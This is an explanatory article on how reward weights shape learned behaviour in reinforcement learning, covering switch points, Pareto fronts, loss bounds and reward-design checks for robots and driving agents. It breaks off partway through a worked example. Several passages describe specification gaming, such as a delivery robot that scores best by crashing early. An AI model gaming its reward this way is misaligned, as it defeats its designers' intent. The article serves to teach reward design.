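# Reward weights in reinforcement learning: how they shape learned behaviour and when small changes matter

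## What reward terms and weights are

In reinforcement learning, a reward weight is a number that sets how much one part of a reward counts relative to the others. Engineers who train a robot to walk usually want several things, such as forward progress, smooth motion, low energy use and no falls. They write a separate score for each, multiply each score by its weight, and add the results to get a single reward. The learning algorithm uses only that sum, so the weights determine how it trades off speed, smoothness and safety. Changing the weights can make the same robot move quite differently, even if the software and the scores stay the same.

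### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state. The rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

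Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this scheme to a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. The state consisted of the motor angles, the body's tilt and its rate of change, and a short history of observations and actions. Each action set the swing and extension of each leg. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, or 10 seconds, and ended early if the robot fell. After about 400 episodes, roughly two hours of training on the physical robot, the Minitaur walked at 0.32 metres per second.

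What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step that passes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

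An actor-critic method trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of states or actions. The method uses the critic's estimates to update the actor, so that actions with higher predicted returns become more likely.

### The weighted sum

A reward with several parts normally has the form

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a reward term, which scores one thing, and each w is its weight. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), on four-legged robots, uses exactly this sum and sorts its terms into two groups. Task terms reward the robot for matching a commanded velocity, and style terms discourage bouncing, swaying, high torques and abrupt changes of action.

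Because the reward is a sum of weighted terms, the total return is a weighted sum of component returns. A component return is what a policy earns on one term alone, before weighting. Changing a weight changes how the component returns add up, and so can change which policy has the highest total return, but it doesn't change how far a given policy walks or how much it shakes.

The Minitaur reward has four terms. In words, for each step:

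r = 1.0 × (distance moved forward) − 0.05 × (size of the joint acceleration) − 0.5 × (size of the roll angle) − 1.0 × (folding of the front legs past a limit)

A motion capture system measured the distance, which is the only term that rewards walking. The acceleration penalty, which the researchers computed from the last three actions, discourages jerky movement. Haarnoja and colleagues found it necessary to penalise roll (the sideways tilt of the body) and folded front legs because these were "the common failure cases". The folding term is zero until the angle of a front leg drops below −0.3 radians, then grows in proportion to the excess.

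The last two columns of the following table are illustrations of what each weight does. They are not experimental results.

| Term | Weight | If the weight were zero, the robot might | If the weight were very large, the robot might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward distance | 1.0 | stand still, since only penalties remain | lunge forward and fall |
| Joint acceleration | 0.05 | shake and jerk its legs | barely move |
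| Roll angle | 0.5 | lean or topple to one side | creep with a wide stance, or stand |
| Folded front legs | 1.0 | tuck its front legs under and shuffle | hold its front legs stiffly, far from the limit |

Published experiments on other robots support parts of this account. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that low penalties on joint torque and velocity made the dog-sized robot ANYmal move unnaturally, while high penalties made it stand still. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) removed every penalty and kept only the reward for matching a commanded velocity. The resulting policy tracked velocity as well as that reward allowed but scored badly on all the removed penalties.

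A reward term's effective weight is its influence on behaviour in practice, which depends on its weight, its typical size, and how often and how long it applies. The weights alone therefore can't be read as shares of importance. In the Minitaur reward, for example, the distance term has a weight of 1.0 and the roll term has a weight of 0.5. Suppose distance is in metres and angles are in radians. At 0.32 metres per second, the robot covers 0.0064 metres in a step of 0.02 seconds, which adds 0.0064 to the reward. A roll of one degree is about 0.0175 radians, which subtracts about 0.0087. One degree of roll thus subtracts more than a step forward adds, although the roll term has half the weight. If distance were in centimetres, the distance term would be a hundred times as large at the same weight.

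Current rewards for legged robots make the same point on a larger scale. *Shape Your Body* (2026) trains robots of many shapes on a reward with 23 terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains the humanoid Unitree H1 with a weight of −200 on its termination term and −0.000000125 on joint acceleration, a ratio of more than a billion. Nobody thinks smooth joints matter a billion times less than staying upright. The two quantities simply come in very different sizes. (The minus signs are a matter of convention. Some researchers give penalties negative weights, while others, as with the Minitaur, keep the weights positive and subtract.)

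### Scale and ratio

Multiplying all four Minitaur weights by 10 makes them 10, 0.5, 5 and 10. Every policy then earns exactly ten times its former return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying only the roll weight by 10 makes the weights 1.0, 0.05, 5 and 1.0. This can change the ranking, because policies that tilt a lot now lose much more reward than policies that tilt a little.

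The reward scale is the factor that multiplies the whole reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, changing it does not affect which policies are optimal, as long as it stays positive. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) derives this from the fact that scaling the reward multiplies every policy's expected return by the same factor, so the same policies still have the highest return. The optimal policy can change only if the ratios between weights change, and even then the same policy may remain optimal over a wide range of ratios.

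A reward with n weights therefore has only n − 1 independent choices. The ANYmal researchers fixed the cost of a fall or a violated joint limit at 1 and tuned the other terms around it, reasoning that "only the ratio between the cost coefficients is important" for the final performance. Switching from metres to centimetres in the Minitaur example does change the ratios, because it enlarges one term and leaves the other three unchanged.

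The result does not hold for maximum-entropy methods such as soft actor-critic, the kind used on the Minitaur. These methods also reward the agent for the randomness of its actions, so they respond to the scale of the reward, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even for standard algorithms, the result describes the optimal policy and not the process of learning, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that these algorithms can also be very sensitive to reward scale.

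### Three meanings of "fragile"

Practitioners often call reward weights fragile, or say that a small change in them ruined a policy. They can mean any of three different problems, and the remedy depends on which one they have.

A small change in a weight can sometimes switch the optimal policy abruptly. For example, suppose a Minitaur robot can either walk with a single fixed gait or stand level with its legs extended. Standing earns a return of zero whatever the weights. Walking earns a positive return when the roll weight is low, but that return falls steadily as the weight increases. Once it drops below zero, standing becomes optimal.

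Many other weight changes have gradual effects. Aractingi and colleagues varied the weight on power loss for Solo12, a light four-legged robot, and tested each policy in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second. Raising the weight a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10, reduced average power from 16.2 to 7.7 watts but increased the velocity error from 0.083 to 0.198 metres per second, and the intermediate weights gave results in between. A designer could choose a weight from this range without much worry.

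However, they report that training failed above a weight of 10. This is a different kind of fragility, because the learning algorithm may be failing to find a good policy even though the reward ranks policies well. The standing ANYmal is a clear example. The researchers attributed its behaviour to standing being a good local minimum of the cost when motion penalties are high. Any small departure from standing raises the cost, so the algorithm stays there even if a good walk would score better. They fixed this with a curriculum, multiplying the penalties by a factor that began at 0.3 and rose towards 1 during training, so that the robot learned to move first and to move well afterwards.

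Aractingi and colleagues did much the same, starting the penalties at zero, and compared the results with training at full penalties throughout. Without the curriculum, learning was slower, runs differed more from one another, and the final reward was lower. Both versions ended with the same weights, and hence the same optimal policy, so the difference must have come from training. A robot standing still is therefore not, by itself, evidence that its weights favour standing.

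A policy can also train smoothly, earn a high return, and still not be what the designer wanted. In a mild example from *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), researchers trained walking policies for a large collection of robot bodies. They increased the penalties linearly from zero, which they say made training less sensitive to the exact coefficients. One set of weights worked for every body, but they still adjusted four of the weights for the humanoids to get a better style of gait.

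The true reward is what the designer wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as "not directly accessible" in practice. The proxy reward is the function the designer uses in training instead. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when an agent scores well on the stated reward without doing what the designer intended. Misweighting, where the proxy has the right terms but the wrong relative weights, is one of several ways a proxy can go wrong.

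The folded front legs of the Minitaur could belong under either of the last two headings. If shuffling on folded legs earned a higher return than walking properly, the problem was the reward without the folding term. If shuffling earned less, the learning algorithm had got stuck even though the reward already favoured walking. Haarnoja and colleagues call the behaviour a failure case but do not say which explanation applies. Scoring both gaits on that same reward would show which is correct.

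## How a change in weights changes the best policy

Comparing two gaits on the same reward takes only arithmetic, once someone has measured what each gait earns on each term. The score of a policy under a set of weights w is

J_w = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ

where J₁, J₂ and so on are the policy's component returns. For a given policy, raising w₁ by 0.1 moves the score by exactly 0.1 × J₁, whatever the other weights are. In mathematical terms, the score is linear in the weights.

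*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a mine. Each policy yields an expected number of kilos of each mineral, and the weights are the day's prices, so the score is the money the minerals would fetch. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) uses the same fact to calculate a policy's value under new weights without further training. The agent learns the expected discounted total of each reward feature under the policy, then multiplies those totals by the new weights and adds the results.

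The best policy does not follow such a simple rule, because new weights can put a different policy on top.

### Four policies and one weight

Suppose a walking robot earns reward for progress and loses reward for jerky movement. The weight on progress stays at 1, the weight on the jerk penalty is w, and the robot has only four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Progress | Jerk penalty | Score |
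|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast and rough | 10 | −8 | 10 − 8w |
| B, slower and smooth | 7 | −3 | 7 − 3w |
| C, standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, in between | 8 | −5 | 8 − 5w |

On a graph with w along the bottom, each score is a straight line. It starts at the policy's progress and falls at a rate set by its jerk. The best score at any weight is the height of the highest line there, and these highest points together form the upper envelope of the lines. Here are some values:

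| Weight w | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 0 | 6.5 | A |
| 0.55 | 5.6 | 5.35 | 0 | 5.25 | A |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.0 | A and B tie |
| 0.65 | 4.8 | 5.05 | 0 | 4.75 | B |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.0 | B |
| 2.2 | −7.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −3.0 | B |
| 2.5 | −10.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | C |

A switch point is a weight at which the best policy changes. Setting 10 − 8w equal to 7 − 3w gives w = 0.6, where B overtakes A. Setting 7 − 3w equal to zero gives w = 7/3, or about 2.33, where standing still overtakes B.

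Between switch points, changing the weight has no effect on the best policy. B remains the best policy when w more than triples from 0.7 to 2.3, but raising w from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces A with B, which cuts jerk from 8 to 3 and progress from 10 to 7. So the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect unless the designer knows where the switch points are. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that doubling the reward for a power plant's output won't necessarily double the output.

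One thing about the response is predictable. When the weight on a term rises and the other weights stay put, the best policy's component return on that term can't fall. To see why, let π be best at weight w and π′ be best at a higher weight w′. Policy π scores at least as well as π′ at w, and π′ scores at least as well as π at w′. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

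(w′ − w) × (Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π)) ≥ 0

so π′ earns at least as much as π on term i. This is a useful check on training. If a designer raises the jerk penalty and the trained robot becomes jerkier, the optimum can't have moved that way. Either training fell short of the best policy in at least one of the runs, or the measurement was noisy.

Switch points also depend on units. If an engineer records jerk in a unit a hundred times smaller, the penalties become 800, 300 and 500, and the switch points move to 0.006 and about 0.023. A weight of 0.1, which looks cautious, now produces a robot that stands still. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, describe the same trap: an objective on a much larger scale than the others dominates the sum even at a small weight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement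 learning task.)

The best policy can also change gradually. Suppose the robot can walk at any speed v, with progress v and a jerk penalty of −v². Its score is v − wv², which is highest at v = 1/(2w). Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the best speed from 1 to about 0.91, a response like the one Aractingi and colleagues measured when they varied the power weight on Solo12. Here the envelope has a different best policy at every weight, and neighbouring policies are almost identical. A large jump occurs only where there is a gap in the range of good policies. In the four-policy example, the gap is between A and B, with only D inside it.

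### Policies that no weight selects

D is a reasonable compromise. It makes more progress than B and causes less jerk than A, and no other single policy beats it on both terms. But D is never the best policy, because it beats B only when w is below 0.5 and A only when w is above about 0.67. It comes closest at w = 0.6, where it falls 0.2 short of the best policy.

To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with progress on the horizontal axis and the jerk penalty on the vertical axis. For a given w, all points with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. If we slide this line towards higher scores, the last policy it touches is the best one. That policy is always on the edge of the convex hull, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and at least one best policy is always at a corner. At a jerk penalty of 5, the edge from A to B is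 at a progress of 8.2. D has the same jerk penalty but a progress of only 8, so it lies just inside the hull.

Small differences in a policy's quality can change which weights make it best. If D's progress were 8.3 instead of 8, D would be a corner and would be best for weights between about 0.57 and 0.65. A designer searching in steps of 0.1 would find it at 0.6, but one searching in steps of 0.25 would miss it.

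A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every term and better on one. Among the four policies, D is Pareto-optimal, as are A, B and C. Roijers and colleagues stress that the set of Pareto-optimal policies differs from the set of policies that some choice of weights selects, and they use the mine as an example. One site has only the first mineral, a second has only the other, and a third has some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If the third site yields too little, though, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable, so a weighted sum can't express the owner's preference.

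### What mixing policies changes

Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin before each episode and walks as A with probability 0.4 and as B otherwise. Its average progress is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2 and its average jerk is 5, so it matches D on jerk and beats it on progress. If the probability of A is 0.36 instead, the averages are 8.08 and 4.8, which beat D on both terms. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy and point out that only neighbours on the hull are worth mixing. An even mixture of A and C, for example, averages 5 for progress and 4 for jerk, and B alone does better on both.

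An agent can sometimes benefit from mixing actions without choosing between them at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an older example with one state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two reward terms. Always taking the third action is Pareto-optimal among the policies that repeat a single action, but alternating between the first two earns more on both terms whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

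Mixing policies fills in any concave regions between their average returns. Li and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with discounting, the average returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the matching result for long-run averages and shows that every Pareto-optimal corner is best for some set of positive weights. Some papers still list concave regions as a limitation of linear weights, including *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This is compatible with the proofs, because a concave region can appear in a finite problem, but only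 if the designer rules out mixtures or the policy network can't represent them.

However, no weight makes a particular mixture the single best policy. At w = 0.6, A, B and every mixture of the two score 5.2, so the reward does not favour the mixture with a jerk of 5. At any other weight, either A or B scores higher than every mixture. A designer who wants a particular mixture therefore has to build it explicitly.

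Luo and Pappas show how to build one without a coin toss for the whole episode. Two policies at neighbouring corners differ in their action in exactly one state, so it is enough to randomise there. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits that state:

α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

Here b is the share the designer wants the first policy to have in the long-run averages, ν₁ and ν₂ are the fractions of time the two policies spend in the state, and α is the probability of taking the first policy's action there. If the designer wants an even blend (b = 0.5), and the first policy spends 30 per cent of its time in that state while the second spends 10 per cent, then α is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, rather than 0.5.

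The one-state result also shows how little a policy needs to change at a switch point. A problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 59,049 deterministic policies, but only 20 of them differ from a given policy in a single state. Li and colleagues use this to search from corner to corner instead of trying weight after weight. A change in one state can still transform behaviour. If a policy already contains a good response for every phase of walking, changing its action in the standing state from "stay" to "step" turns a motionless robot into a walking one. (Li and colleagues prove their version for almost all finite problems. A neural network, which shares its parameters across states, need not change so neatly.)

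Whether a mixture is an acceptable substitute for D depends on what the designer cares about. If jerk matters only for average motor wear, the mixture is better. If a jerk above 6 breaks the gearbox, the mixture breaks it in 40 per cent of episodes and D never does. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. Roijers and colleagues add that a random choice can be wrong in itself, for example when a policy decides a patient's treatment.

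A designer who needs D itself can combine the terms in a non-linear way. One option is the Chebyshev function, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal on each term, weights the shortfalls, and judges the policy by the largest one. Take the ideal to be a progress of 10 with no jerk, and give jerk a weight of 0.4. The largest weighted shortfalls are then 3.2 for A, 3 for B, 10 for C and 2 for D, so D wins. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) applies this method to a version of the deep-sea treasure benchmark that has concave parts, and sets the ideal slightly above the best value seen so far on each objective. (A cap on jerk of 5 would also pick out D among the four.)

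With a non-linear score, the scores of individual steps don't add up to the score of their total. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the ideal total is (3, 3) and two steps earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). Together the steps reach the ideal, for a Chebyshev score of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. Standard reinforcement learning relies on rewards that add up over time, so it can't optimise such a score directly.

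### The discontinuity theorem

The example compares whole policies, but an agent chooses one action at a time. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the jumps for individual actions, mainly to explain erratic behaviour in language models. It uses the optimal action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q.

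Xu assumes that the sets of states and actions are compact (roughly, bounded and including their edges), that the transition probabilities and the reward vary continuously, and that the discount factor is below 1. A problem with finitely many states and actions always meets these conditions, except possibly the one on the discount factor. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them at any state and action.

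Three results follow from these assumptions:

- If two rewards differ by at most e, their optimal action values differ by at most e/(1 − γ). Values therefore never jump.
- If every state has a single best action, and this remains true for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward.
- If some state has a tie between finitely many best actions, any rule that picks one optimal action per state is discontinuous at that reward.

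The proof of the last result works backwards from values to rewards:

1. Start with a reward for which actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state, and suppose the policy takes a₁.
2. Raise the optimal action value of a₂ in that state by a tiny amount ε. Let the increase fade smoothly to zero around it, leaving the other tied actions where they were.
3. Find the reward that would produce these new values. The Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to its reward and the value of the next state, gives it directly: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the expected highest Q in the next state).
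4. This new reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ). Under it, a₂ is the only best action in that state, so the policy must take a₂.

Step 4 holds however small ε is. The new reward can be as close as anyone likes to the old one, yet the action still switches from a₁ to a₂. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't avoid the problem. With two tied actions, the probability of a₂ jumps from one half to 1. (Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, smooths out these jumps.)

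We can conclude less about weights from the theorem than it may seem, because the increase in step 2 can favour any action in any state, while a weight can change the reward only in proportion to an existing term. At w = 0.6, a small change in the weight breaks the tie between A and B because they differ in jerk. But two mirror-image gaits, one leading with the left foot and one with the right, tie at every weight if they earn the same on every term. Xu's construction could separate them only by adding something new to the reward, such as a tiny bonus for leading with the left foot.

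How common ties are also matters. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, say that the best policy usually changes continuously with the reward, apart from sparse jumps. They report this as what they see in practice and accept that someone could contrive exceptions. In their example, an agent on a grid earns c times its horizontal position. It should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c, so a change in c alters the best policy only if it crosses zero. Xu expects ties to be much more common in language models, where a reward for the right final answer gives the same score to every line of reasoning that reaches it.

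A small reward error can also change the best action when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose the best action in a state has a value Δ higher than the second-best. By Xu's bound on values, a reward error can close this gap only if it is at least (1 − γ)Δ/2 per step. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1, any error below 0.005 per step leaves the best action unchanged. This threshold shrinks with the gap and is zero at a tie.

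This theory describes the exact optimum, which real training seldom reaches. Xu acknowledges that sampling and gradient noise disturb a policy throughout training, and that an agent learns only from the states it visits. To test the theory, Xu trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward model. Xu then trained another with a slightly modified safety reward model, and the results shifted noticeably across safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. These findings fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Xu trained only one model per setting and the shifts could be ordinary variation between runs rather than a jump in the optimum. The effect of removing the prompts also shows that the final policy was sensitive to more than its reward.

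### What a wrong weight costs

Even when the best policy's behaviour changes abruptly, keeping the old policy may lose little. The two policies have the same score at the switch point by definition, and just past it the old policy scores only slightly lower than the new one.

Suppose the right weight in the four-policy example is 0.55 and the designer uses 0.65. The robot learns B instead of A, so its jerk falls by more than half and its progress by 30 per cent. Under the right weight, A scores 5.6 and B scores 5.35. The mistake lowers the score by 0.25, or about 4 per cent, although anyone watching would see a different gait.

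A short argument gives the general rule. Let π be the best policy under the right weights and π′ the best under the weights actually used, with an error of d in weight i. Under the weights used, π′ scores at least as well as π. Moving to the right weights changes the comparison between them by d times their difference in component return i. So the loss is at most

|d| × |Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π′)|

In the example, this bound is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The actual loss is half of that because the switch point, 0.55, is halfway between the two weights, and only the distance from there to 0.6 counts. If several weights are wrong, the bound is the sum of the products for each weight.

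A more general bound covers any error in the reward. Suppose the reward used differs from the right one by at most e at every step. Any policy's return then differs between the two by at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which adds up to e/(1 − γ). The error can make the right policy look worse by that much and the wrong one look better by the same amount, so the loss is at most

2e/(1 − γ)

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound of this form for reusing old policies on a new task. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) derives it step by step and also allows for errors in the estimated values. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the analysis to tasks that differ in their dynamics as well as their weights, with a guarantee that weakens as the dynamics grow further apart. This applies to a robot that trains in simulation and then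 walks on a real floor.

The general bound is often too loose to be useful in practice. Suppose the Minitaur from the previous section, with γ = 0.99, should have a roll weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the robot can tilt by up to 0.5 radians, the reward error can reach 0.05 per step, and the bound allows a loss of 10. By comparison, walking at 0.0064 metres per step earns a discounted return of only about 0.64 from distance. The rule based on component returns gives a tighter bound. If the two policies differ in roll by an average of 0.02 radians, their component returns differ by about 2, and the loss is at most 0.2. Designers can therefore estimate the loss much more usefully from logged component returns than from the size of the reward error alone.

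### When the bound is no comfort

Both bounds assume that training finds the best policy for the reward it is given. If training finds a worse policy, the designer loses additional reward, and this loss can be large even when the weight error is small.

They also measure the loss by the right weights, which the designer may not know. Suppose we take 2.2 to be the right jerk weight and the designer uses 2.4. The robot then stands still instead of walking as B, for a loss of only 0.4. Most designers would rightly call that a failure, which means 2.2 was not the right weight either, because under it walking scores only 0.4 more than standing still.

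The most serious failure comes when the proxy reward lacks a term that matters. Suppose B is smooth because it drags its feet along the ground, which causes wear that the designer would penalize by 6 if anyone measured it. The proxy still rates A and B equally at w = 0.6, but A scores 5.2 on the true reward and B scores −0.8. Moving the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the best policy from A to B, which lowers the true score by about 6 while the proxy return hardly changes. The bound of 2e/(1 − γ) still holds, but e is no longer small because it includes the whole missing term.

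Xu proves a related result for ties. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but in some state it reaches, another action is just as good by that reward. If that action would earn more on the missing term, the policy is not optimal for the full reward. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer the better action, but Xu shows that even a very small addition to the reward can be enough to change the agent's choice.

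If two policies aren't tied, the new term needs enough weight to outweigh the difference between their scores. At w = 1, B scores 4 on the proxy and D scores 3. If D doesn't drag its feet, the wear term has to take more than 1 point from B to put D ahead, so it needs more than a sixth of its full weight. With the wear term at full weight, D is the best of the four policies for any jerk weight between about 0.67 and 1.6, although no jerk weight made it the best before the term was added.

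## Writing the terms and choosing first weights by hand

A designer can catch many bad weights before training anything, by working out what a few plausible behaviours would earn. The figures can be rough, because the errors worth catching at this stage are often tenfold or more. The calculation goes in this order:

1. Write each term with its unit, such as "1 per metre of progress" or "10 per crash".
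2. Estimate how large the term is on a step where it applies, how often it applies, and for how long.
3. Multiply these by the weight to get the term's effective weight over an episode.
4. Put the resulting trades into words, such as "one crash costs as much as 20 seconds of delay".
5. Change any weight that implies a trade nobody would accept, and repeat the calculation before training.

As a formula, step 3 is

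effective weight = weight × typical size × number of steps on which the term applies

With discounting, the first N steps of an episode count as (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) undiscounted steps, which is always less than 100 when γ is 0.99.

A reward term affects what is learned only if its total differs between behaviours. A penalty of 0.05 per step has no influence if every episode lasts 500 steps, because every policy then loses the same total of 25, but it has a lot of influence if the robot can end the episode early.

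Expressing reward weights in physical units often reveals errors that are hard to see in the bare numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reconstructed the rewards in ten published papers, largely by writing to their authors. The reward from the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA adds 1 per metre travelled and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues give on a scale from 0 to 1. A crash that wrecks the car therefore cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, while driving fully onto the pavement cancels the reward for 2 metres.

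Some reward terms are wrong at any weight. Suppose a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it completes. A service that always drops its passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Two terms can also penalise the same thing. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car, so the combined penalty may be larger than the designer intended.

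One way to choose first weights is to price every outcome, which puts all the terms in one unit. Knox and colleagues found this easier than they had expected for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Passenger comfort and obedience to the law are harder to price.

### When crashing early is optimal

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a 10-metre corridor. A step lasts 0.1 seconds and the robot's top speed is 0.2 metres per second, so a crossing takes 500 steps. The episode ends when the robot arrives, when it crashes, or after 600 steps. The designer wants prompt, safe crossings and writes three terms:

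| Term | Weight | Size when it applies | Steps per crossing | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 per metre | 0.02 metres | 500 | +10 |
| Time | −0.05 per step | 1 | 500 | −25 |
| Crash | −10 per crash | 1 | at most 1 | −10 |

The crash has by far the largest weight per event, but time has the largest effective weight. One crash carries the same penalty as 200 steps, or 20 seconds. Since a crossing takes 50 seconds, the robot can save time by crashing.

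Without discounting, a full crossing earns 10 − 25 = −15, and standing still until time runs out earns −30. Crashing into the nearest wall after 20 steps, with no progress, earns −1 − 10 = −11. Crashing is therefore the best of the three, and a learning algorithm that finds it is working correctly.

Here is what some possible repairs do to the returns:

| Change | Cross | Stand still | Crash after 20 steps |
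|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15 | −30 | −11 |
| Multiply all weights by 10 | −150 | −300 | −110 |
| Raise crash penalty to 20 | −15 | −30 | −21 |
| Raise crash penalty to 40 | −15 | −30 | −41 |
| Cut time penalty to 0.01 | 5 | −6 | −10.2 |
| Keep charging for time after a crash | −15 | −30 | −40 |

Multiplying every weight by 10 has no effect, because the ratios stay the same. A crash penalty of 20 makes crossing optimal, but crashing still scores higher than not moving. An agent that hasn't yet learned to cross may therefore learn to crash first and then stop exploring. The last three changes make crashing the lowest-scoring outcome, which is safer during training as well as at the optimum.

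Another common fix is a bonus for every step the robot survives. A bonus of 0.05 exactly cancels the time penalty and works. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot gains a net 0.05 per step, so it earns 35 for crossing promptly but almost 40 for waiting just short of the end until time runs out. Adding a constant to every step is harmless only when the agent can't change the length of the episode.

The discount factor also affects whether crashing earns more than crossing. With the original weights and γ = 0.99, crossing earns about −3.0 and crashing about −9.2, so crashing is no longer the better option. Raising γ to 0.999 changes the returns to −11.8 for crossing and −10.8 for crashing, which makes crashing better again. A designer who raises γ to make the robot plan further ahead should therefore recalculate the effective weights.

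The reward in a 2019 paper on urban driving has a milder form of this fault. According to Knox and colleagues' figures, the car loses 0.1 per step for up to 500 steps, 10 for a crash and 1 for leaving its lane. It loses 50 by standing still for a whole episode and about 11 by crashing at once. The car also gains reward for speed, so driving well scores far higher than either, but a car that can't yet drive does better by crashing than by waiting.

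### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of inspection into eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail. In their scheme, failing any of the first four checks below reveals a fault in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
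|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive earns a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
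| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy has a bad habit that raises its return | No catastrophic cases; one racing car kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to make the agent perform better | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
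| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward details, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They assume anyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. Under the CARLA reward, for example, the crash earns 501 and parking earns 0, because the reward for 500 metres of progress outweighs the penalties.

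A reward can pass this test and still be reckless, so they also calculated how often a car may crash before driving becomes worse than parking. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

The number of successful trips per crash is then p/(1 − p). Adding half a trip for the one that crashed and multiplying by the route length gives the distance per crash.

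For example, a 2018 reward for crossing intersections subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side.

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- Waiting for the full 20 seconds earns −1.

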